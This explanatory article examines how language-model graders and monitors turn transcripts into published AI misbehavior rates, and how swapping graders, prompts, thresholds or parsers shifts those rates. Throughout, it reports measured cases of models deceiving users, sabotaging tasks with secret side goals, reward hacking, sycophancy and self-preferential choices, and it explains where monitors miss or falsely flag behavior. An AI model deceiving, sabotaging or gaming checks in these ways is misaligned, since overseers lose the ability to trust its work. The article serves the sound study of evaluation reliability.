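# Language-model graders and the measurement of AI misbehavior over time

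## How a language model turns transcripts into a misbehavior rate

AI developers regularly publish figures for how often their models deceive users, flatter them, sabotage a task or overstep their instructions. People read very few of the conversations behind those figures. A second language model, the *grader*, compares each conversation with written criteria, the *rubric*, and gives it a score. A program then counts the scores that reach a set threshold. Many papers call the grader a judge, and some developers call it a monitor. The model under test is the *target model*. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, call graders the primary way to evaluate safety at scale, and note that researchers rarely evaluate the graders themselves beyond checking their agreement with people on simple, fixed test sets. This gap matters most when readers compare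 figures from successive releases, because a developer that replaces its grader can change the rate without any change in the target model.

Developers use graders mainly because there is too much for people to read. When Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, it argued that the volume and complexity of possible behaviors far exceed what researchers can test by hand. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the tool's current version, a full default audit runs more than 170 scenarios for up to 30 turns each, and the rubric has 38 dimensions. A grader finishes the reading in a few hours. The documentation calls the cost non-trivial, but it is small compared with the wages of people doing the same work.

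### Two reports, a year apart

In August 2025 OpenAI published GPT-5's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model's release. To estimate how often the model deceived people in ordinary use, OpenAI took a large sample of realistic conversations and ran a monitor over the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and about 4.8% of those from the older o3. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave a rate of 0.063%, or 34 flags in 54,218 tasks.

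The 2026 figure is one-thirtieth of the 2025 figure, but the two measure different things. The 2025 figure counts only deception, while the 2026 figure covers eleven categories of misaligned behavior, up from six in earlier cards. The conversations also differ. For Astra, OpenAI took coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model write that turn while another language model simulated the tools. The 0.063% includes only flags at severity 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged another 13.62% of tasks at severity 1 or 2. If those are counted as misbehavior, the rate shows a sixfold rise since 2025 instead of a fall.

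Neither figure comes with the name of the model that did the flagging, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the difference comes from the grader. The figure in between doesn't help much either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put GPT-5.2 Thinking at 1.6%, based on a sample of pre-release test traffic. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.6 card that its severity levels were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. In the Astra card, it gave a broader warning about a different group of safety scores, because policies, graders and datasets all change over time. OpenAI does endorse a narrower comparison, in which it ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks and classified both with its monitor. The monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

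### One transcript's way through the pipeline

OpenAI uses its monitors on conversations that real users began. Many other misbehavior rates come from conversations that a language model stages from start to finish. The steps in this method are easiest to follow in Bloom, an open-source tool that measures one chosen behavior at a time. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors, including delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs and makes them worse.

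The researcher first writes a *seed*, a configuration file that describes the behavior, names the models to use and may include example transcripts. A language model reads the seed and explains what the behavior is and how it arises. It then invents scenarios, one of which might involve a user who believes he can talk to his pet by telepathy. That scenario would describe the situation, the user's character, the instructions the target model will receive and how the target might come to go along with the delusion.

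An *auditor model* then writes the target model's system prompt and the user's opening message, reads the reply, and continues playing the user, for five turns in this test. If the scenario requires tools, the auditor model also makes up their output. The conversation ends when it reaches the turn limit or when the auditor model judges that the behavior has appeared. Gupta and colleagues call the resulting transcript a rollout.

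The grader reads the transcript and scores the presence of the behavior from 1 to 10. It can also score side qualities, such as whether the scenario was realistic or whether the target model seemed to notice the test. A transcript counts as misbehavior if its behavior score reaches the *threshold*, which is 7 in Bloom's benchmarks. Suppose the target model plays along with the idea of telepathy with the dog for three turns and then gently suggests that the dog may not be answering. One grader could reasonably give that a 6 and another a 7, but only the 7 would count toward the misbehavior rate.

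Each suite contains 100 rollouts, so reclassifying one transcript changes the suite's misbehavior rate by one percentage point. Gupta and colleagues generated three suites for each pairing of model and behavior and reported the spread between them. With sixteen models and four behaviors, that came to 19,200 transcripts, which would take a person 1,600 hours to read at five minutes each. The team hand-labeled 40 transcripts to check the grader against human judgment.

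Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role in these benchmarks except that of target model. It invented the scenarios, played the user and graded the result. Rerunning the benchmark with a newer "evaluator" therefore changes the conversations as well as the scoring, and the conversations affect the scores considerably. Gupta and colleagues gave four auditor models the same scenarios and kept Opus 4.1 as grader throughout. One test compared an ordinary model with a copy instructed to grow steadily peppier during a conversation. The average scores of the two differed by about 1 point with GPT-5 as auditor model and by about 6 with the other auditor models. Measuring the effect of the grader alone requires regrading the same transcripts, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* gives a command for doing so with stored Petri logs.

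The resulting percentage is a share of staged scenarios, all designed to elicit the behavior, so it does not estimate how often users will encounter it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the behavior's real prevalence in the models they test is generally unknown.

### Averages are not rates

Bloom can also report the average score across a suite, which can rank models differently from the rate. Suppose one target model scores 5 on all 100 transcripts, for an average of 5 and a rate of zero. Another scores 10 on 40 transcripts and 1 on the other 60, for an average of 4.6 and a rate of 40%. The average ranks the mildly bad model as slightly worse, while the rate ranks the one with severe failures as worse. The rate is usually more useful for rare and serious behavior, but it records only which side of the threshold each transcript fell on.

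Petri's published charts show average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. In Anthropic's first set of results, the highest score for deceiving the user was about 0.07, which does not mean that the model deceived users in 7% of conversations. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 181 scenarios with each of two auditor models and had three graders score each of the 362 transcripts, so each target model's averages rest on 1,086 gradings. Anthropic advises reading the results as relative because the absolute values depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out the behavior, which it calls largely arbitrary.

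### What belongs to the instrument

A grader consists of a model's weights, the prompt around the transcript, the rubric inside that prompt, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the parser that extracts a score from the model's answer, and the threshold applied to that score. A change in any of these can change the misbehavior rate, but reports often identify a grader only by the name of its model.

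The most visible change to a grader is a change of weights, which often happens just because somebody updated an example. Safety Research's *First audit*, an older Petri tutorial, uses Claude Opus 4 as the grader. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for Bloom's current version, uses Claude Opus 4.6 in its example, and the re-scoring command in the Petri documentation uses Opus 4.7. A team that copied the current example for each audit would have changed graders twice without deciding to.

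The prompt determines what the grader sees. OpenAI's monitor judged the chain of thought. Petri's grader reads every branch of a conversation, including those the auditor model abandoned and restarted. In Bloom's sabotage test, Gupta and colleagues told the grader about the target model's secret side task, which makes the sabotage much easier to spot than if the grader had to discover the task itself.

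A small addition to a rubric can change the verdict on a whole class of cases. Bloom has a test for self-preferential bias, in which a model that should choose neutrally picks its own work. An example in Meridian Labs' documentation adds a line telling the grader to count any such choice, whatever reason the model gives. Without that line, a grader might excuse a target model that argued well for its choice. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an experiment in which graders changed verdicts even when the rubric was reworded without changing its meaning. The effect remained after the analysis accounted for differences between graders and for ambiguous items. A grader's training also affects how it applies the rubric. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 graders and found that they could learn from new information in the prompt but were broadly unlikely to revise a judgment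 when the prompt defined safety differently from the definition they had learned in training. Two graders with the same rubric may therefore apply somewhat different standards.

Sampling settings control how random a grader's answers are. When Gupta and colleagues had graders score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot, and varied more without extended reasoning. In the rubric-rewording experiment, some verdicts changed between identical runs even with the randomness set to zero. If the researchers had not subtracted this noise, they would have named the wrong grader as the least stable.

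Changing the reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, can even change how the target models rank. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models for self-preferential bias under different configurations and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orders. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out least biased at every effort level. The result is a reason for caution, but with only four models ranked and the setting affecting the auditor model as well as the grader, it doesn't show how much of the change came from the grader.

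The parser gets little attention. Graders usually return their verdicts in JSON, a structured text format, and sometimes the JSON is malformed. Researchers then have to decide whether to drop the transcript, run the grader again, or count the transcript as misbehavior or not. In one part of the rewording experiment, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reports 153 comparisons in which the answer to the reworded rubric was unreadable. Treating all of them as changed verdicts raised the share of changed verdicts to 26.6%, and the researchers carried both figures forward. The severity threshold also affects how many transcripts count as misbehavior. On the same tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 and more than 7,000 at severity 1 or 2.

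### True rate, sensitivity and specificity

The standard for judging a grader's errors is what careful human raters would flag if they applied the same rubric. The *true rate* is the share of transcripts those raters would flag, so it is only as good as the rubric and changes with it. The *measured rate* is the share that the grader flags. *Sensitivity* is the share of transcripts the raters would flag that the grader also flags, and *specificity* is the share of transcripts the raters would leave unflagged that the grader also leaves unflagged.

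OpenAI estimated that its 2025 deception monitor had a sensitivity (which it called recall) of 84%. The table below applies that figure to 1,000 invented transcripts with a true misbehavior rate of 5%. It also assumes a specificity of 98%, which is reasonable for such a monitor because one that flags 2.1% of all responses cannot be flagging much more than 2% of the clean ones.

| | Grader flags | Grader does not flag | Total |
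|---|---|---|---|
| Truly misbehaving | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Truly clean | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The grader misses 8 of the 50 bad transcripts and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 good ones, so the measured rate is 6.1% when the true rate is 5%. The false alarms outnumber the misses, even though the grader is far more accurate on good transcripts, because there are so many more good transcripts than bad ones.

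Published results include false alarms of this kind. After GPT-5.2 failed some items in a test on images and self-harm, OpenAI reviewed the failures by hand, found false positives caused by the grader, and concluded that the model met its launch requirements.

Developers often report *precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that are truly bad, instead of specificity. OpenAI reported a precision of 81% for the 2025 monitor. Precision transfers less reliably than specificity from one setting to another, because it depends on how common the misbehavior is. In the table, 42 of the 61 flagged transcripts are truly bad, a precision of 69%. If half of the 1,000 transcripts were truly bad, the same grader would flag 420 of them and only 10 clean ones, and its precision would be 98%. OpenAI estimated its 81% on an internal collection of deceptive and honest conversations, so the figure holds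 for live traffic only if deception is about as common there as it was in that collection.

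## Why a new grader changes the rate when the tested model has not changed

A grader flags the bad transcripts that it recognizes and the clean ones that it mistakes for bad, and the measured rate adds the two groups together. Let θ be the true rate, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. Of N transcripts, θN are bad, and the grader flags a share q₁ of those. The other (1 − θ)N are clean, and the grader flags a share 1 − q₀ of them by mistake. Dividing all the flags by N gives the measured rate, p:

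p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Replacing the grader changes q₁ and q₀, so p can move while θ stays where it was.

Suppose a target model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts and the grader catches 90% of those cases, which adds 0.9 percentage points to the measured rate. If the grader's specificity is 0.99, false alarms add another 0.99 points, and the measured rate is 1.9%. On the same transcripts, a grader with a specificity of 0.97 would give 3.9%, and one with a specificity of 0.999 would give 1.0%. Upgrading from 0.97 to 0.99 therefore appears to halve misbehavior, and upgrading again to 0.999 appears to nearly halve it again.

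A better grader can also hide an increase in the target model's misbehavior. If the true rate doubles from 1% to 2% while the grader's specificity improves from 0.97 to 0.999, the published rate falls from 3.9% to 1.9%.

### Why specificity dominates when misbehavior is rare

Clean transcripts make up a share 1 − θ of the total, so a one-point change in specificity moves the measured rate by 1 − θ points, while a one-point change in sensitivity moves it by θ points. The two effects are equal only when half of all transcripts are bad. At a true rate θ of 1%, specificity has 99 times the effect of sensitivity. A fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60 would then lower the measured rate by only 0.3 points, and a fall in specificity from 0.990 to 0.987 would raise it by about as much.

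Rearranging the formula makes two other consequences easier to see:

p = (1 − q₀) + θ(q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The term 1 − q₀ is a floor on the measured rate, so a target model that never misbehaves still gets a measured rate of 1% from a grader with a specificity of 0.99. The factor q₁ + q₀ − 1 is below one for any imperfect grader, so it shrinks the differences between target models. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, true rates of 1% and 2% become measured rates of 1.9% and 2.8%, so a model that misbehaves twice as often as another looks only about 50% worse. If the specificity is 0.97 instead, the measured rates are 3.9% and 4.7%, and the relative difference is even smaller.

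*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gives real values for the formula. The paper concerns emergent misalignment, in which harmful examples from one narrow area lead a model to misbehave in unrelated ones. On 320 responses with human labels, the grader, Claude Opus 4.8, had a sensitivity of 0.851 and a specificity of 0.989. In one group of responses, people labeled 31.3% as misaligned and the grader labeled 27.5%, close to the 27.4% that the formula predicts for the grader.

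The same grader would overstate the rate of rarer misbehavior. At a true rate of 1%, the measured rate would be 1.9%, and more than half of the grader's flags would be false. Its missed cases and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of about 7%, so it understates rates above that and overstates rates below it. These estimates are rough because the published figures imply that the specificity is based on only three false alarms among 273 clean responses. That count is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.2%, so at a true rate of 1%, the measured rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.0%.

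A grader's sensitivity and specificity also depend on the transcripts it grades. In a further audit for *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, a rater reviewed 80 outputs from other experiments, including some with scores near the threshold. The rater confirmed all 14 of the grader's flags and found 20 cases the grader had missed. The grader's sensitivity was about 0.4 on these outputs, compared with 0.851 on another set of transcripts, partly because these outputs included more close calls.

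### Scores near the threshold

Suppose that in a suite of 100 transcripts, two reach the threshold of 7 and four score 6. A new grader agrees with the old one on everything except those four, which it scores as 7. The average score rises by only 0.04 points, too little to notice, but the misbehavior rate triples from 2% to 6%. If a new grader instead adds one point to every score, the average rises by one point regardless of the transcripts, but the change in the rate depends on how many transcripts were just under the threshold.

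Most research on emergent misalignment follows a scoring protocol from Betley and colleagues, which *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) sets out in detail. GPT-4o reads each response twice, once to score its alignment from 0 to 100 and once to score its coherence. A response counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. The protocol excludes responses with a coherence score below 50, along with refusals and stray computer code. The grader therefore determines both the numerator and the denominator of the rate, so a new grader that scored coherence more strictly would change the rate even if it counted the same responses as misaligned.

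In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that built Bloom) tested how much the misalignment rate depends on whether the "below 30" cutoff includes a score of exactly 30. They used GPT-4o mini's scores for responses from a model fine-tuned on bad legal advice. The rate was 26.87% when a 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% when it counted as misaligned, because about 15% of the coherent responses scored exactly 30. Papers that use the protocol do not always state how they count a score of 30.

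A researcher can partly fix this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigned to each, instead of using the single score it writes. The result is almost never exactly 30, and for the legal responses this method gave 32.71% under either rule. However, OpenAI's interface does not offer these probabilities for GPT-5 mini. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment called EMERGE, describes the same obstacle with later models. GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for the probabilities, and the GPT-5 releases from 5.1 to 5.6 return at most five of them, compared with twenty from the previous generation. A team that moves to a newer grader may have to change its scoring rule at the same time, and either change could then explain a jump in the rate.

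The choice of cutoff can also change the apparent size of an effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a form of training lowered the rate of emergent misalignment, and checks the result by applying different cutoffs to the same stored GPT-4o scores. The rate fell at every cutoff tested, but by 1.6 percentage points with a cutoff of 20 and 6.7 points with a cutoff of 40. The reduction was larger at 40 because the training had mostly eliminated responses that scored between 20 and 40.

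Graders also differ in how much of the scale they use. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same 100 responses from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini gave 81% of them a 0 or a 10, while Haiku did so for 39%. Moving a threshold within the middle of the scale would change few of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts but could change many more of Haiku's, so a threshold chosen carefully for one grader may be a poor choice for its replacement.

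### The same responses under two graders

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues also had two graders score the same responses from two fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy was fine-tuned on 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, and the other on 200 harmless answers involving manure, stool samples and similar subjects. Each copy produced 1,200 responses. The table gives the share of coherent responses that counted as misaligned.

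| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini, score below 30 | GPT-4o mini, score of 30 or below | GPT-5 mini, score below 30 | GPT-5 mini, score of 30 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | 3.72% | 9.62% | 8.02% | 12.87% |
| Manure and similar topics | 3.15% | 6.78% | 5.18% | 7.18% |

Under the stricter reading of the threshold, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini more than doubled the rate for the first model. The 4.3-point increase is larger than the entire 4.01% rate an earlier study reported for a model trained on deliberately misaligned code. The experiment includes no human labels for these responses, so it cannot show which grader was more accurate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues conclude that absolute percentages cannot be compared between studies that use different graders.

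The usual agreement statistics are poor predictors of how much a new grader will change the rate. When two graders score the same N responses, their rates differ by (A − B)/N, where A is the number of responses that only the first grader flags and B is the number that only the second flags. Two graders can therefore disagree often and still produce the same rate, as long as A equals B.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), GPT-4o graded 250 responses that a Claude model had already graded for unsafe compliance. The two graders agreed on 238 of them (95.2%). The 12 disagreements would have changed the unsafe rate by 4.8 percentage points if they had all gone in the same direction, but they nearly cancelled out, so the two graders' rates were almost the same.

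*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) studied unsafe overconfidence in medical answers, where a model gives a firm diagnosis or treatment plan without enough information to support it. GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same 3,534 responses with the same rubric and agreed on 67%. Of the 1,162 responses they disagreed on, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 and Sonnet 5 flagged 15, so GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was 32 percentage points higher.

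The choice of grader also affected the study's main result. Afrasyab gave four target models the same questions with an ordinary prompt and with a cautious one that told them to list the missing evidence and hold back if there was too little. The cautious prompt cut unsafe overconfidence from 49.3% to 24.7% by GPT-5.4-nano's scores, but by only 13.1 points, about half as much, by Sonnet 5's. Subtracting the rates before and after an intervention removes a constant false-alarm rate, but the true difference is still multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. A comparison that uses the same grader throughout can therefore misstate the size of a change even when it gets the direction right.

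### Uniform shifts and uneven ones

A change of grader does less damage if it affects every target model alike. If a grader has the same sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ on all of them, and q₁ + q₀ is above 1, its measured rate rises linearly with the true rate, starting at 1 − q₀ when the true rate is zero. Any two such graders will rank the models in the same order, even if their percentages are far apart. Rankings can change when a grader makes more mistakes on one model's transcripts than on another's.

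In Afrasyab's data, one grader made many more mistakes on some tested models than on others. The rates from the two graders, GPT-5.4-nano and Sonnet 5, differed by 4.7 percentage points for Grok 4.3 and by 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Physicians who reviewed a sample without seeing the graders' labels agreed with Sonnet 5 on all 46 disputed answers they could judge. GPT-5.4-nano's extra flags were therefore mostly false alarms, and far more of them were on Gemini's answers than on Grok's.

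Measured against physicians' labels on a separate set with more unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano had a sensitivity of 1.00, an estimate based on six unsafe answers, and a specificity of 0.55. If that specificity applied everywhere, the grader would flag at least 45% of any target model's answers. Yet it flagged only 12.0% of Grok's answers to the ordinary prompt, against 80.7% of Gemini's. The physicians' set leaned toward difficult cases, which explains some of the mismatch, but one pair of error rates cannot describe this grader on all four models. In a smaller test with contradictory medical evidence, GPT-5.4-nano's scores suggested that the cautious prompt made Gemini more overconfident, while Sonnet 5's scores suggested that it made Gemini less so.

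Rewording the grader's prompt can shift the measured rates unevenly, even if the grader model stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded all the responses with twelve different prompts. The prompts shared one definition of harm but differed in wording, in whether they described the grader as an expert, and in whether they asked for a verdict on each claim or on the whole response. The table shows the percentage of responses that counted as harmful under two of these prompts.

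| Grader's prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each claim | 15.3 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Judge the whole response | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the prompt nearly doubled the rate for DeepSeek V3 and nearly tripled it for Sonnet 4.6, but barely changed it for GPT-4.1 and lowered it for MiniMax M2. It also reversed the ranking of GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6. Across all twelve prompts, the rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while the rate for GPT-4.1 never changed by more than about two points. Most of the variation came from rephrasing. Rates still differed by up to 20.1 points between prompts with the same structure and the same description of the grader.

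Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.89 across all pairs of prompts. DeepSeek V3 came last under every prompt, and the models whose order changed most often were mostly neighbors in the middle of the table. A second experiment divided the prompts among three graders, and the average fell to 0.74. It is hard to tell how much of that drop came from changing graders, because GLM-5 graded with all the prompts of one wording, and that wording had also produced high rates when Sonnet 4.6 used it.

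A change of grader affects some results more than others, partly because of the subject matter. In Zhang's first experiment, the harmful rate for requests about copyrighted text varied by 39.6 points with the prompt. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and requests for harassment did not vary at all. It is debatable whether a loose paraphrase of a song lyric does harm, so the verdict depends on how the prompt is phrased. A new grader will therefore change the measured rate more for a target model that often answers such requests with a paraphrase than for one that refuses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a similar pattern across models. The graders largely agreed on the safety of responses about violence, but in another category Claude Haiku marked most responses as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model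 should not give that kind of advice in regulated fields. Other graders were more lenient. If a developer replaced one of them with Haiku, the target models that answer such questions most readily would appear to have become less safe.

### When the ranking survives

Model rankings often stay the same when the grader changes. The largest test of this is in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which covers eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini both scored about five million responses for eight behaviors, including deception and sycophancy, to measure how much more misaligned each model became after fine-tuning. The two graders ranked the eight models identically and gave them similar scores. Ministral 3 14B, the most affected model, scored 0.551 with one grader and 0.579 with the other, while Qwen3.8 27B, the least affected, scored 0.001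 and 0.000.

The ranking also changed little when the researchers recalculated it for fifteen combinations of alignment and coherence cutoffs, with alignment cutoffs ranging from 10 to 50. Only four of the eight models, with scores between 0.197 and 0.236, changed position, and none moved by more than one place.

The benchmark's scoring formula partly explains this stability. It divides the increase in the misalignment rate by the room left for an increase. If the rate was r before fine-tuning and r′ afterward, the score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r). If a grader catches every bad response but also raises false alarms, then q₁ = 1 and the measured rate is p = 1 − q₀(1 − θ). The measured increase is then q₀ times the true increase, and the measured room is q₀ times the true room, so q₀ cancels and the score is correct. Real graders miss some bad responses, so the cancellation is imperfect, and it fails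 if fine-tuning changes the responses in a way that alters the grader's error rates. Grader error does not cancel at all in a simple misbehavior rate, such as those developers publish for a single model.

The eight models' scores also varied widely. A grader that errs by a few hundredths cannot change the order of models scoring 0.565, 0.306 and 0.079, but it can come close to reversing models with similar scores. Qwen3 8B was ahead of Gemma 3 12B by 0.028 when Llama 3.1 70B was the grader, but by only 0.005 when GPT-4.1 mini was. Successive releases from one developer may well be this similar, and a trend line is supposed to show their order.

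Smaller comparisons mostly show the same pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same models' unsafe rates under three graders and notes that the absolute judgments varied more than the relative order. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the two graders' average scores were 3.23 and 4.37 out of 10, and the correlation between their rankings of the 100 responses was 0.60. They agreed more on which responses were better than on how good each one was, though a correlation of 0.60 still leaves considerable disagreement about the order.

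The size of the change also depends on which grader replaces the old one. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three graders score the same Petri audits for harmful compliance, reward hacking (gaming a task's success measure) and sycophancy. The rankings of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were strongly correlated, at 0.88 to 0.92 depending on the behavior. MiniMax M2.5's rankings were less correlated with the other two, at 0.60 to 0.73. Replacing GLM-5.2 with MiniMax M2.5 would therefore reorder many more transcripts than replacing it with Kimi K3, which would keep most of them in roughly the same order. Even the switch to Kimi K3 could change the rate, because two graders can rank transcripts similarly while one gives higher scores overall.

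### Whether an upgrade makes a better grader

Developers usually replace a grader because a newer model is available and they expect it to grade better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested that expectation in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Their study covers answer quality and preferences between answers, not misbehavior, but it is a rare systematic comparison of older and newer graders.

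The graders were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from MiniMax: M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7. They graded answers from four datasets with human labels. LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers, designed so that the worse answer looks attractive. PandaLM supplied 894 pairs on a broad range of topics, and Chatbot Arena supplied 1,997 pairs in which users had picked a favorite. For Judge's Verdict, the graders rated 200 answers to technical questions on a three-level scale.

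Each path has three upgrades, and the team tested each upgrade on the three datasets of paired answers, for 18 tests in total. They used McNemar's test, which compares graders using only the items that one got right and the other got wrong, to check whether the split was too lopsided to be chance. Because a few of 18 tests can look significant by chance, they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Two results remained significant after the correction, both for the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one up. One was on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%, and the other was on Chatbot Arena.

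None of the nine MiniMax tests was significant, even before the correction, and no MiniMax release differed from its predecessor by more than 2.2 percentage points. The largest Qwen3 model was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar, at 67.8%, but less accurate on PandaLM (76.9%, down from 77.9%) and Judge's Verdict (53.0%, down from 59.5%). Those two declines are within the margin of error. No grader in the study, which included two from other companies, was best on every benchmark. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, M2.7 on PandaLM and Xiaomi's mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena.

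Larger and newer graders were less easily swayed by irrelevant features. The team showed each grader the LLMBar pairs in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0% of its verdicts and the MiniMax models between 11.7% and 14.7%, with the newest, M2.7, at the top of that range. Padding an answer with harmless filler misled the smallest Qwen3 model 54.7% of the time and the MiniMax models about 13% of the time. Across the eight graders on the two paths, the more accurate graders tended to change fewer verdicts when the order was swapped (a correlation of −0.957), though this comes from one dataset.

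The MiniMax upgrades could still have disrupted a series of measurements, because Yang and colleagues tested accuracy, and a grader's accuracy can stay the same while the misbehavior rate it produces changes a great deal. For example, a set of 1,000 transcripts might include 50 bad ones. One grader flags all 50 but also flags 30 clean ones, while another flags no clean ones but misses 30 of the bad ones. Both are right 97% of the time, but the first gives a misbehavior rate of 8% and the second 2%. An upgrade with no significant effect on accuracy could replace one kind of error with the other.

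Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) note in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that scores on a numerical scale also tend to transfer unreliably between graders without calibration. In their own tests on chat answers, having the grader score each criterion separately instead of all at once greatly changed the absolute scores but did not change the models' ranking.

### Why more votes help so little

People often deal with an unreliable grader by collecting several verdicts on each item and taking the majority. If a grader is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts will be right 84% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models by sampling the same grader repeatedly, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.

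The votes' errors were strongly correlated. The correlation, ρ, is 0 when one vote's error doesn't help predict the next vote's and 1 when every vote repeats the same error. On LLMBar, the measured ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models. By a standard statistical formula, K votes with correlation ρ carry as much information as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes. Five votes are therefore equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes at a ρ of 0.95 and about 1.34 at a ρ of 0.68. The accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

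To predict such results, the team assumed that each item has its own chance of getting a correct vote. They drew that chance from a beta distribution whose average is the grader's accuracy and whose spread depends on ρ. When ρ is high, the grader gets most items either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, so asking again changes little. The median error of this prediction was 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 points for a prediction that assumed independence. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict. The graders all worked from the same prompt, and using several model families was not enough to make their mistakes independent.

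Letting graders debate had a much larger effect, but the experiment can't show why. Pairs of graders debated the LLMBar items for up to three rounds, and when the smallest Qwen3 model debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. However, the program recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened, so some of the improvement may come from graders later producing verdicts that the program could read.

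The high correlations mean that repeated grading mainly removes random variation from a misbehavior rate. If a grader has a specificity of 0.97 because it consistently mistakes a certain kind of clean transcript for a bad one, it will make the same mistake each time it grades that transcript. These false alarms will stay in the measured rate until somebody changes the grader, and the rate will then fall even though the target model has not changed.

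## How closely graders agree with human raters

A grader's sensitivity and specificity determine how much the measured rate differs from the true rate, but researchers who compare a grader with human raters often publish neither. Instead, they publish an overall measure of agreement, usually percent agreement, Cohen's kappa or a Spearman correlation. Any of these can be high even when the grader produces a badly wrong rate.

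### Percent agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Percent agreement is the share of transcripts on which the grader and the human raters reach the same verdict. It works poorly for rare behavior. If the raters flag 10 of 1,000 transcripts, a grader that never flags anything agrees with them on the other 990 and scores 99%. A grader that catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 10 others is far more useful, yet it scores 98.9%.

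| Grader and transcripts | Both flag | Only people flag | Only grader flags | Neither flags | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags, 1% bad | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Useful grader, 1% bad | 9 | 1 | 10 | 980 | 98.9% | 0.62 |
| Same useful grader, 50% bad | 450 | 50 | 5 | 495 | 94.5% | 0.89 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If the raters actually agree on a share p_o of the transcripts, and would agree on a share p_e by luck alone, then

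κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

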